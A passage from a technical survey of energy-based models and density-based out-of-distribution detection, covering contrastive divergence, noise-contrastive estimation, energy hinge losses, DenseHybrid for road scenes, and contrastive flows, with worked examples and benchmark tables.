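The log-likelihood of an input x is −E(x) − log Z. Training does not need Z itself, only the gradient of log Z. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, derive that gradient as follows, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's parameters:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx = ∫ [exp(−E(x)) / Z] · (−∇E(x)) dx

The fraction in square brackets is the model's own density p_θ(x), so the integral is an average over samples from the model. With angle brackets for averages, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood over the training data is

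⟨∇E(x)⟩ over the data − ⟨∇E(x)⟩ over the model's samples

Gradient descent lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's current samples. If the model wrongly gives some region low energy, its samples will fall there and training will raise that region's energy. Once the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two effects cancel and training stops.

Drawing those samples is the expensive part. A common method is Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random input and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy while adding noise:

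x_{k+1} = x_k − (ε²/2) ∇ₓE(x_k) + ε z_k

Here ε is the step size, z_k is fresh Gaussian noise and ∇ₓ is the derivative with respect to the input. The result follows the model's distribution only in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, but practical versions stop early. Contrastive divergence starts each run at a training image and takes a few steps, and its persistent form continues from where earlier runs ended. Song and Kingma warn that short runs bias the gradient, so the model may not capture the data faithfully. A short run also explores only part of the space, and if the model wrongly assigns low energy to a region that no run reaches, that energy will stay low.

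For years this difficulty confined the method to small images. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (October 2026), Lee, Gladstone and Du trained a transformer on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, using 40 Langevin steps per update. They first compressed each picture from 196,608 values to 4,096. The model reached an FID of 3.82. FID measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, and lower is better. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer of similar size, scores 9.62 without guidance. Lee and colleagues also use the energy as an outlier score, without training on auxiliary outliers. Good samples show that the energy is low in the right places along the sampler's path, but not that it is high for every kind of outlier.

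### Detection without outliers

Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested whether energy-based models detect outliers better than flows do when neither trains on outliers. They trained energy-based models in three ways:

- Contrastive divergence used 100 Langevin steps, because training with 20 steps consistently diverged.
- Sliced score matching fits the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, in which Z does not appear.
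- VERA trains a second network to generate the negatives.

The in-distribution data were pictures of clothing, two tables of measurements and CIFAR-10. The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), with in-distribution data as the positive class. With equal numbers of in-distribution and outlier inputs, random guessing gives 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives about 31%. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

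| Density model trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | LSUN | SVHN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow flow | 58.3% | 74.7% | 63.0% | 31.6% | 50.2% |
| Energy, contrastive divergence | 50.5% | 43.9% | 54.4% | 60.7% | 76.2% |
| Energy, score matching | 53.8% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Energy, VERA | 56.0% | 74.0% | 67.4% | 37.3% | 46.3% |
| Contrastive divergence with a classification loss | 49.8% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
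| Contrastive divergence on a classifier's features | 77.9% | 66.2% | 80.6% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

Contrastive divergence avoids the reversal on SVHN on average, but its results there have a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, and it does worse than the flow on three of the five test sets. Across all datasets, Elflein and colleagues found that contrastive divergence beat flows by 11.9% and VERA by 4.3%, while score matching did 4.3% worse. They selected models using validation outliers, partly from CelebA and CIFAR-100, so even these modest gains relied on some outlier data.

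The team then looked for ways to improve detection and found that supervision helped most, though its effect depended heavily on how it was added. Adding a classification loss to the density loss improved detection of real-world outliers by 29.6% on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the clothing and tabular data. On CIFAR-10, it made two of the three training methods worse. It also reduced detection of artificial inputs, such as noise and constant images, by 11.7%, because a heavily weighted classification loss made density rise with distance from the data. Training the energy-based model on the features of an already trained classifier worked better, with an average gain of 53.7% on real-world outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues had seen a similar improvement when they trained a flow on features instead of pixels.

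Narrow layers that compress the network's internal features to a fifth of their size also raised detection of real-world outliers on CIFAR-10, by 15% to 20% depending on the training method. Elflein and colleagues had also suspected that energy-based models benefit from reducing an image to a single number, whereas a flow must preserve every dimension. They concluded that this plays a minor role, since every energy-based model does it and not all of them beat flows. That evidence is indirect, and it applies only to the reduction built into every energy-based model, because the narrow layers also reduce dimensionality and did improve detection.

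Raising the energy of a model's own samples doesn't reliably stop it from favouring simple images, a problem also seen in flows. On random noise smoothed to different degrees, the models trained without labels gave smoother images higher likelihood, while a model trained with labels did not.

Results from 2026 on smaller problems are more encouraging. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* combines an energy-based model with an autoencoder and reports higher energy for outliers than for MNIST digits. However, MNIST is an easy test, and the paper's tables give the best scores reached at any point in training. These may overstate the performance a user would get without outliers for choosing when to stop.

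### What a fixed outlier set changes

Suppose only three inputs exist. A is the in-distribution data, B is an auxiliary outlier, and C is neither but starts with the lowest energy. Training adjusts each energy separately. The fourth column shows the result of two maximum-likelihood steps of size 1. The last column shows the result of training that lowers A's energy to a margin of −1 and raises B's to a margin of 1.

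| Input | Starting energy | Starting probability | After two maximum-likelihood steps | After training with B as a fixed outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in-distribution | 0 | 11% | −1.53 | −1 |
| B, auxiliary outlier | 0 | 11% | 0.24 | 1 |
| C, in neither set | −2 | 79% | −0.71 | −2 |

Under maximum likelihood, most of the model's samples are C, so training raises C's energy the most, and it soon exceeds A's. When B is the only negative, training doesn't change C's energy, so C remains the most normal input under the model even though the training loss is zero. Setting A's margin at −3 would put A's energy below C's, but C's energy still wouldn't change, and some other input could have even lower energy than A.

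In a real network, changing the weights to raise the energy of B also changes the energy of C, perhaps in the right direction if C resembles B. Detecting unseen outliers therefore depends on how the network generalizes from the auxiliary outliers, whereas sampling from the model would have found C directly.

Training against fixed negatives also has no natural stopping point, because the average energy of the data minus that of the outliers can fall forever. The same problem arises when log-likelihoods are simply subtracted in a flow. Similar trouble can arise when a generator supplies the negatives but does not match the model. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual loss is then only a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood. Minimizing it can favour parameters for which the bound is inaccurate,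 and in the paper's toy experiment the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity. The paper's method avoids this by minimizing an upper bound when updating the energy. A fixed image collection provides no comparable bound, so practical methods use margins.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

There is one established way to learn a density from fixed negatives. *Noise-contrastive estimation* trains a classifier to tell data from noise, where the noise comes from a distribution p_n with a known density. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier's probability that x is data is

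p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + p_n(x)), where log p_θ(x) = −E(x) − c

The number c stands for log Z and is learned along with the energy. Song and Kingma show that for a sufficiently flexible model, the best classifier has p_θ equal to the data density. The method therefore yields a normalized density without sampling from the model.

A classifier trained to distinguish data from noise can recover the data density only if the noise density p_n is known. The classifier learns the log-ratio log p_data(x) − log p_n(x), and adding log p_n(x) gives the log-density of the data. That term has a simple formula for Gaussian noise, but nobody knows it for 80 Million Tiny Images, so a classifier trained against those images gives only the ratio.

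The ratio of in-distribution density to auxiliary density can rank inputs very differently from in-distribution density alone. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10% of the in-distribution data and 10% of the auxiliary set, and another makes up 0.1% of the in-distribution data and 0.001% of the auxiliary set. The first kind is 100 times as common in the in-distribution data, but its ratio is 1 while the second kind's is 100, so the rarer images rank as more normal. This ranking may be useful for detection, but it does not measure how common an input is.

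The sigmoid penalty of Schirrmeister and colleagues is close to noise-contrastive estimation. With a temperature of 1, it would be the noise term of the noise-contrastive loss, except that the general network's density estimate replaces the known noise density p_n.

The noise must also be close to the data, though not identical to it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, describe the *density chasm*, where a classifier separates data from noise almost perfectly but still estimates the ratio of their densities badly. If the data come from N(0, 1) and the noise from N(10, 1), the true log-ratio at x = 0 is 50. A classifier that outputs 20 there is wrong by a factor of about ten trillion, yet its loss there is only two billionths of a nat, so training does almost nothing to correct the error. With whole images, the gaps in log-likelihood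 are far larger.

Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the noise M times as much weight. This multiplies each input's contribution to the gradient by M/(M + r), where r is the model's density divided by the noise density. At r = 1,000, the factor is 0.001 in the standard method (M = 1) and 0.5 with M = 1,000. As M grows, the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood, but its variance can grow too, so the amount of data limits how large M should be. Turning the result into a density still requires knowing the noise density. Elflein and colleagues left noise-contrastive methods out of their comparison because these methods assume a noise distribution close to the data.

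### Fine-tuning the energy of a classifier

The best-known energy loss for outlier exposure does not fit a density at all. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start with an ordinary image classifier. For each image x it outputs one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax converts them into class probabilities. They define the energy as

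E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The energy is close to the negative of the largest logit when one class dominates. It keeps information that the class probabilities discard. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 5, −3 and −4, but the energies are about −10 and −5. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number have top class probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

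The same property shows why this energy isn't a fitted density. Adding any amount to all the logits for an image shifts its energy by that amount but leaves the class probabilities, and hence the classification loss, unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of in-distribution images, and they call the score "theoretically aligned with the probability density". However, no term in the loss compares the energy with how common an image is. One can write exp(−E(x))/Z for any function with a finite Z, including a classifier's energy, but the result need not be the density of the training images. Liu and colleagues describe their training objective as "purely discriminative".

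To widen the gap in energy, they fine-tune the classifier with the ordinary classification loss plus λ times

⟨max(0, E(x) − m_in)²⟩ over in-distribution images x + ⟨max(0, m_out − E(x′))²⟩ over auxiliary outliers x′

The first term penalizes in-distribution images with energy above m_in, and the second penalizes auxiliary outliers with energy below m_out. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, with λ = 0.1. An image at −11.19 then has a penalty of 11.81² ≈ 139 before weighting, while an auxiliary outlier at −7.11 has a penalty of 2.11² ≈ 4.5. Much of the initial pressure therefore makes the classifier's logits larger on familiar images. (The main text of the paper lists the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round, which matters to anyone who copies them. The appendix has them in the order that separates the two sets.)

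The margin loss of Hendrycks and colleagues constrains only the difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues tried a single margin like this and found that the difference could stay stable while the energies kept drifting. Two separate margins fix the scale of the energies. Lee and colleagues address the same drift in their generative model by penalizing the squared energies.

### Results of the energy hinge loss

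The experiments fine-tuned a WideResNet classifier for ten epochs, using Tiny Images with the CIFAR images removed as auxiliary outliers. The table's results are all for classifiers, averaged over six test sets: textures, SVHN, Places365, two versions of LSUN, and iSUN. FPR95 treats in-distribution data as the positive class. Outlier exposure here means training with Hendrycks and colleagues' penalty for uneven predictions on outliers, then scoring inputs by the top class probability.

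| In-distribution data | Method | Auxiliary outliers | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top class probability | No | 51.0% | 90.9% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | No | 33.0% | 91.9% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 98.3% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 3.3% | 98.9% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top class probability | No | 80.4% | 75.5% | 24.04% |
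| CIFAR-100 | Energy | No | 73.6% | 79.6% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | Yes | 58.1% | 85.2% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 47.6% | 88.5% | 24.58% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from using auxiliary outliers, and the energy loss adds a smaller gain. The comparison with outlier exposure changes both the loss and the score, so it does not isolate the effect of the hinge terms. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed.

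The gain on CIFAR-100 is uneven. FPR95 on SVHN falls from 65.9% to 29.0%, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement over outlier exposure. The gain on each of the other five test sets is between 4 and 7 points. iSUN remains difficult, with an FPR95 of 67.2%. A score based on the distance from a classifier's features to the class averages achieves 26.1% there without this fine-tuning, so a large, varied outlier set did not make the energy the best score on every test set.

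Liu and colleagues also compare their classifier with models that do fit a density. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they list an AUROC of 43% for an earlier energy-based model trained on its own samples, and 67% for the density of JEM, which trains one network as both a classifier and an energy-based model. Their classifier reaches 99% after energy fine-tuning, but only it was trained with auxiliary outliers, so the comparison is little evidence of the value of the energy formula itself.

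### Later changes to the loss

The margins depend on the scale of the network's logits. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 evaluation on images of plant diseases, therefore sets each margin from the energies that the classifier gives to validation images before fine-tuning, instead of reusing the published values. This is sensible, but it requires a validation set of outliers as well as an auxiliary set.

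Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to the hinge loss because it ignores Z. That does not affect how a finished model ranks inputs, but fine-tuning changes Z, so lowering an image's energy need not raise its likelihood. They estimated Z from a set of test images and found that it fluctuated considerably during fine-tuning. Their alternative loss applies a sigmoid to the difference between a negative's energy and an in-distribution image's energy, so Z cancels.

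Their negatives are training images that have been transformed, for example by rotating, blurring or rearranging patches, rather than a separate image collection. With those negatives, switching from the hinge loss to the difference loss raised the classifier's average AUROC from 96.2% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100. But the switch lowered AUROC from 77.4% to 75.2% when CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, which is one of the hardest pairs.

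The objection is correct, but the new loss does not restore maximum likelihood. In the contrastive gradient, the log Z term raises the energy of the model's own samples. Cancelling Z removes that term, so the loss still raises the energy of only the chosen negatives. The new loss is better understood as another way to separate two sets of images, and its CIFAR-100 results support it better than the theory does.

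*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) weights auxiliary outliers differently because a trained classifier assigns them to its classes very unevenly. The method counts how many outliers fall into each class, then gives a higher margin and a larger weight to those that resemble the classes with the most outliers. Choi and colleagues report better detection than with the original hinge loss in ordinary image classification, in classification with very unequal class sizes, and in road scenes.

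### DenseHybrid and road scenes

A self-driving car must locate unfamiliar objects in an image, such as cargo lying on the road. Segmentation networks label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and an outlier detector for them must score every pixel. Langevin sampling is impractical at this resolution. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022) give this as their reason in *DenseHybrid* for training an unnormalized density on outliers instead of on samples from the model.

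DenseHybrid adds two outputs to a segmentation network. The first is the same energy that Liu and colleagues use, calculated from the class logits at each pixel. The second is a binary discriminator, which estimates the probability P(out | x) that the pixel belongs to an outlier. The outlier score combines them:

s(x) = log P(out | x) + E(x)

Grcić and colleagues write the second term as −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the unnormalized density, but the two are equal. They paste objects from another image collection into ordinary road scenes, so one training image contains both in-distribution and outlier pixels. The loss then has three parts:

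- On in-distribution pixels, the network learns the correct class.
- On all pixels, the discriminator learns to tell the pasted objects from the scene.
- On outlier pixels, training raises the energy.

No separate term lowers the energy of in-distribution pixels. The class loss does this indirectly, since it raises the logit of the correct class.

Z disappears from the derivation because the loss adds the log-likelihood of one set of pixels and subtracts that of another. This plain subtraction fails for flows, and the published loss has no margin to limit it. In principle, the network can keep reducing the loss by lowering every logit on the pasted objects. In practice, the weight β on the outlier terms and the length of training limit this, but neither sets a target for the energy. As with Liu and colleagues' classifier, exp(−E(x)) need not match how often a patch occurs in road scenes.

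Grcić and colleagues combine the two outputs because they fail in different places. In a two-dimensional toy example, a discriminator misses outliers in areas that its negatives did not cover, while a density model spreads probability too widely and accepts some outliers near the data. The combined score does better than either output alone.

The energy can correct a mildly mistaken discriminator but not one that is very confident in its mistake. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the discriminator can only reduce the score. An ordinary road pixel with an energy of −12 and an outlier probability of 1% scores −16.6. An unfamiliar object with an energy of −4 and the same probability scores −8.6, so it is still ranked as more unusual than the road. But if the discriminator gives that object a probability of one in a million, its score falls to −17.8 and it is ranked as more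 normal than the road.

Grcić and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the standard road-scene benchmarks of 2022, with almost no extra computation compared with segmentation alone. They also introduce a stricter test, open-mIoU. It sets the detector's threshold to catch 95% of outlier pixels, marks every pixel above the threshold as unknown, and measures how well the network still labels the ordinary scene. A detector that flags large areas of normal road scores lower on this test, even though its ordinary segmentation accuracy would look unaffected. They find that imperfect detection reduces performance on this measure by more than the small drop usually reported.

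Other road-scene detectors use the hinge loss directly. PEBAL, for example, applies it to objects cut from the COCO image collection and also trains the network to abstain on unfamiliar pixels. Choi and colleagues replaced the hinge loss in PEBAL with their balanced version and improved its detection on Fishyscapes, a benchmark of street scenes with unexpected objects. Their margins for this network were −12 and −6, much closer together than the −23 and −5 used for CIFAR-10.

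## What does the trained score measure?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary maximum likelihood training makes the score equal to log p(x), where p is the density of the in-distribution data. Adding a penalty on auxiliary outliers makes the score a comparison of p with q, the density of those outliers, and the loss determines which comparison it is.

### A difference of two densities

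The simplest objective is the average log-likelihood of the in-distribution data minus that of the auxiliary outliers. Schmier and colleagues derived what a density model p_θ learns from it. As an integral, the objective to maximize is

∫ p(x) log p_θ(x) dx − ∫ q(x) log p_θ(x) dx = ∫ [p(x) − q(x)] log p_θ(x) dx

Each input's log-likelihood now has the weight p(x) − q(x) instead of p(x). Where p exceeds q, this is ordinary maximum likelihood for data whose density is proportional to p − q, so the model learns that density. Where q exceeds p, the weight is negative and the best density is zero. The ideal model is therefore

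p_θ(x) = max(p(x) − q(x), 0) / C

where C makes the total equal 1.

Suppose only five kinds of input exist, numbered 1 to 5. They make up 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the in-distribution data, and 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 0% of the auxiliary outliers. Subtracting the outlier shares from the in-distribution shares gives 0.5, 0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and 0. Setting the negative values to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives a density of 5/6 for input 1, 1/6 for input 2 and zero for the others.

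This result needs the clamp that Schmier and colleagues apply, because plain subtraction has no maximum. The clamp sets a floor below which lowering an outlier's log-likelihood no longer improves the objective. If the floor in the example corresponds to a probability of 0.001, the optimal probabilities are 0.8325, 0.1665, 0.001, 0 and 0. Input 3 stays at the floor because it also occurs in the in-distribution data, so the likelihood term raises its probability whenever it falls below the floor. Input 3 makes up 10% of the in-distribution data, but a detector using this score would probably flag every occurrence of it.

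A floor set above the log-density of the in-distribution data switches off the outlier term, so the flow just learns p. For a new dataset, Schmier and colleagues suggest training an ordinary flow first and basing the floor on the log-density that 90% of the in-distribution data exceed. The exact value made little difference when they trained on the cat class of CIFAR-10, where four different floors all gave an AUROC of about 92.8%.

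Elsharkawy and Kahn (2025), in *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation*, derived a more general version while looking for rare Higgs boson events in simulated particle collisions. They multiply the outlier term by a weight c, and the ideal density becomes the positive part of p − c·q, rescaled to total 1. In the five-input example, this gives:

| Weight c | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Inputs 4 and 5 |
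|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any input whose ratio p/q is c or less gets zero density. A larger weight rejects more outliers, but at c = 2 it also rejects 40% of the in-distribution data.

The same formula describes the start of training with a margin loss. As long as every pair of images falls short of the margin, the ordinary loss plus λ times the margin loss is equivalent to this objective with c = λ/(1 + λ). The flow on the patrolling robot used λ = 1, which corresponds to c = 0.5. Pairs stop contributing to the margin loss once they reach the margin, so the final density follows no such simple formula.

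The objective is still in use. *CLIP-Flow* (2025) trains a detector of AI-generated images by raising a flow's likelihood on natural images and lowering it on a set of proxy images. The flow's likelihoods therefore reflect the contrast between the two sets more than the density of natural images.

### Scores that rank inputs the same way

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out which outlier scores would be equivalent if training were perfect. They call two scores equivalent when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs the same way, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95 on every test set.

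The first equivalence is between the likelihood ratio and the binary discriminator. A perfect discriminator outputs the probability that x is in-distribution:

p(in|x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λ·q(x))

Here λ is the number of outliers per in-distribution input in training. Dividing the top and bottom by q(x) gives r/(r + λ), where r is the ratio p(x)/q(x). This increases with r for every λ. One classifier can therefore be trained toward the same ranking as the ratio of two density models, and is usually easier to train than they are.

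When the outliers are uniform noise, the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as p alone. A perfect density model therefore ranks inputs the same way as a perfect discriminator between the data and uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues see this as another reason why plain likelihood detects outliers poorly. A network can separate photographs from noise without learning anything about how kinds of photographs differ.

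The energy hinge loss for classifiers leads to the same ranking as the discriminator. Suppose that training gives equal weight to in-distribution images and auxiliary outliers, and write P for p(in|x). The average penalty for giving x an energy E between the two margins is

P·(E − m_in)² + (1 − P)·(m_out − E)²

Its derivative with respect to E is 2P(E − m_in) − 2(1 − P)(m_out − E), which simplifies to 2[E − P·m_in − (1 − P)·m_out]. Setting this to zero gives the ideal energy:

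E* = P·m_in + (1 − P)·m_out

The ideal energy is a weighted average of the margins, and it falls linearly as P rises. No energy outside the margins can be better when P is strictly between 0 and 1, because moving it to the nearer margin always reduces the penalty. The classification loss does not change the ideal energy, because it does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The ideal energy therefore depends on how common an input is only through P.

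The even-prediction penalty that Hendrycks and colleagues use for classifiers has a different optimum. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with K classes, the ideal top class probability is

P·(m − 1/K) + 1/K

where m is the probability of the likeliest class for an in-distribution input that looks like x. The score thus mixes two questions: whether the input is in-distribution, and whether its class is clear. With ten classes, an input with P = 0.86 whose class is a toss-up between two scores 0.44, while one with P = 0.60 and an obvious class scores 0.64.

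Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side assigns equal probability to every country. The classifier is also trained to make this prediction for outliers, such as a poker chip, so its confidence cannot distinguish the coin from the chip, although a discriminator easily could.

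### An input found in neither set

The next table gives the values of these formulas for the five inputs, with equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers. The energy margins are again m_in = −23 and m_out = −5.

| Input | Density p | Outlier density q | Ratio p/q | Normalized difference | Discriminator p(in\|x) | Ideal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.86 | −20.4 |
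| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1/6 | 0.60 | −15.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | −8.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or higher |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | undetermined | 0 | undetermined | undetermined |

The ratio, discriminator and energy rank the first four inputs in the same order. The difference does too, except that it gives inputs 3 and 4 the same score. This makes it slightly worse at detecting the auxiliary outliers, with an AUROC of 84.5% against 86.0% for the other three. No score can separate p from q better than the ratio, so the difference can only have an advantage on other kinds of outlier.

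Input 5 is an unseen outlier, where the ratio is zero divided by zero. Neither the discriminator nor the energy is trained on such inputs, so their values there don't affect the loss. A perfectly trained discriminator could therefore give input 5 an in-distribution probability near 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend auxiliary outliers that cover the whole input space for this reason, but no collection of photographs comes close to covering every possible image.

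Only the two normalized densities, p and the difference, must be low at input 5. Each sums to 1, so any probability placed at input 5 would have to come from inputs 1 to 3, where it reduces the loss. Of the scores that use auxiliary outliers, only the difference is guaranteed to be low at input 5.

The guarantee is weaker for images than for five discrete inputs because of the estimation error that Zhang and colleagues describe in ordinary density models. If a model misplaces a millionth of its probability in a region a billion times smaller than the one that holds the in-distribution data, the density there is about a thousand times the average over the in-distribution region.

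### When the outlier set contains in-distribution data

Large image collections often contain some of the in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images for this reason. In theory, the difference makes this unnecessary. Suppose that only a fraction μ of the auxiliary set consists of outliers and the rest is in-distribution data, so that its density is (1 − μ)p + μq. Then

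p − [(1 − μ)p + μq] = μ(p − q)

Rescaling the density to total 1 removes the factor μ, so the ideal model is the same for any μ above zero. If 90% of the auxiliary set in the five-input example were in-distribution data, the differences would shrink to 0.05, 0.01, −0.03, −0.03 and 0, and rescaling the two positive ones would again give 5/6 and 1/6.

Contamination changes the ratio, but not the order in which a perfectly estimated ratio ranks the inputs. Statisticians call p divided by the mixed density a relative density ratio, and *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) notes that it cannot exceed 1/(1 − μ). Some researchers mix the distributions on purpose to get this bound. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates the bounded ratio first and then recovers the ordinary ratio from it.

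Contamination shrinks the gaps between the inputs' scores. With 90% contamination, the ratios for inputs 1, 2 and 3 become 1.09, 1.03 and 0.77. The gap between inputs 1 and 2 falls from 1.39 to 0.05 nats, so a small error in either density model can reverse their order. The gap between their ideal energies shrinks similarly, from 4.6 to 0.2.

Schmier and colleagues tested this on flows that model image features instead of pixels. The features came from MoCo, a network trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10's horse images, and the auxiliary set mixed ImageNet photographs with more horse images in varying proportions. They trained one flow, which they call a *contrastive flow*, with the subtraction objective and compared it with the density ratio of two separately trained flows.

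The contrastive flow's AUROC stayed almost constant even when 90% of the auxiliary set was horses, and it remained higher than an ordinary flow's. The ratio's AUROC fell as the share of horses grew. When the auxiliary set contained only horses, both methods fell to about 50%, as they should. Training Glow directly on pixels gave similar results, although that training was unstable.

The useful part of the training signal shrinks in proportion to μ, while the random variation between batches does not, so a heavily contaminated set should still need more data to reach the same accuracy. At the contamination levels in this experiment, however, the effect was too small to matter.

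### Difference or ratio?

A density ratio can be misleading even when both densities are known exactly. If the in-distribution density p is N(1, 1) and the auxiliary outlier density q is N(0, 1), the log-ratio log(p/q) is x − ½, which grows without limit as x increases. At x = 10, the ratio is about 8,100 times as high as at the centre of the in-distribution data, although p is only about 10⁻¹⁸ there. The difference p − q is also about 10⁻¹⁸ at x = 10, so a detector based on it would flag the point as an outlier.

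The difference is also less likely than the ratio to rank rare inputs above common ones. Suppose one kind of input makes up 50% of the in-distribution data and 25% of the auxiliary set, and another makes up 1% and 0.01%. The ratio is higher for the second kind (100 against 2), while the difference is higher for the first (0.25 against 0.0099). The difference therefore keeps some information about how common an input is. Whether this helps depends on the application, because it also makes false alarms more likely for rare but legitimate inputs.

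Schmier and colleagues add a statistical argument. Where both densities are small, there are few training examples, so both estimates are noisy. Dividing one small, noisy estimate by another can give a huge result, whereas subtracting them cannot. Research on density ratios outside outlier detection partly supports this. In simulations, *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) finds that a standard estimator recovers the right structure reliably only when the true ratio is bounded. But *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) proves that estimates of unbounded ratios can come close to the best accuracy any method could achieve.

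The following AUROCs, all for density models, come from Schmier and colleagues. The first two columns use CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data. The CelebA figure is the average of two tests, one with male faces as in-distribution data and female faces as outliers, and one with the roles swapped. The image tests use MoCo features with ImageNet as the auxiliary set. The fraud data are a table of card payments, and their auxiliary set is the same table with each column shuffled.

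| Detector | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow | 82.9% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 97.5% |
| Ratio of two flows | 84.7% | 68.3% | 81.5% | 41% |
| Contrastive flow | 84.4% | 90.3% | 85.3% | 97.5% |

The contrastive flow is clearly better on SVHN but no better on CIFAR-100. In the fraud test, the ratio ranks most frauds as more normal than ordinary payments, while the difference does not. The contrastive flow only matches an ordinary flow in this test, so the shuffled table did not help as an outlier set.

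The ratio can do much better than this on raw pixels, provided its two models are alike. Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 by that of a second Glow trained on Tiny Images. The AUROC for SVHN rose from 8.8% to 93.9% without any outlier penalty. When they replaced the second Glow with a PixelCNN++ also trained on Tiny Images, the AUROC was only 16.6%. Two perfect models of Tiny Images would assign the same likelihoods, so much of the gain must come from biases that the two Glow networks share, which cancel in the division.

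The same experiments give indirect evidence that a penalty builds the comparison with q into the trained density. Dividing by the second Glow had greatly changed the ordinary model's results, but it made little difference when the CIFAR-10 Glow was trained with the sigmoid penalty. The AUROC went from 95.5% to 98.6% on SVHN, from 84.9% to 84.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 94.9% to 94.1% on LSUN.

A discriminator has the same weakness as the ratio far from the data, where its boundary continues. Elsharkawy and Kahn show this with two overlapping Gaussians. The density of their contrastive flow drops to zero where a classifier's output crosses 50%, as the formula predicts. Rotating the data moves some background points across the classifier's boundary, but they still land where the flow's density is close to zero. In a ten-dimensional version, the plain classifier was the most accurate under small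 distortions, and a classifier that also received the flows' scores was the most accurate under large ones.

### From ideal scores to trained networks

All these formulas describe the best possible score with unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that training may approach it arbitrarily slowly, and that each method has its own inductive bias. They tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 by training pairs of detectors with equivalent ideal scores.

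The figures in the table are AUROCs. The first pair is a PixelCNN++ and a discriminator trained against uniform noise. The second pair uses an auxiliary set made by randomly altering 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, a method Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019. One detector is the ratio of two PixelCNN++ models and the other is a discriminator.

| Detector | Kind of model | Uniform noise | SVHN | LSUN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
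|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Density model | 100% | 7.1% | 89.0% | 57.8% | 53.0% |
| Discriminator against noise | Classifier | 100% | 71.2% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 47.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | Density model | 100% | 12.6% | 88.9% | 58.3% | 53.6% |
| Discriminator against altered images | Classifier | 100% | 55.1% | 66.1% | 48.5% | 47.1% |

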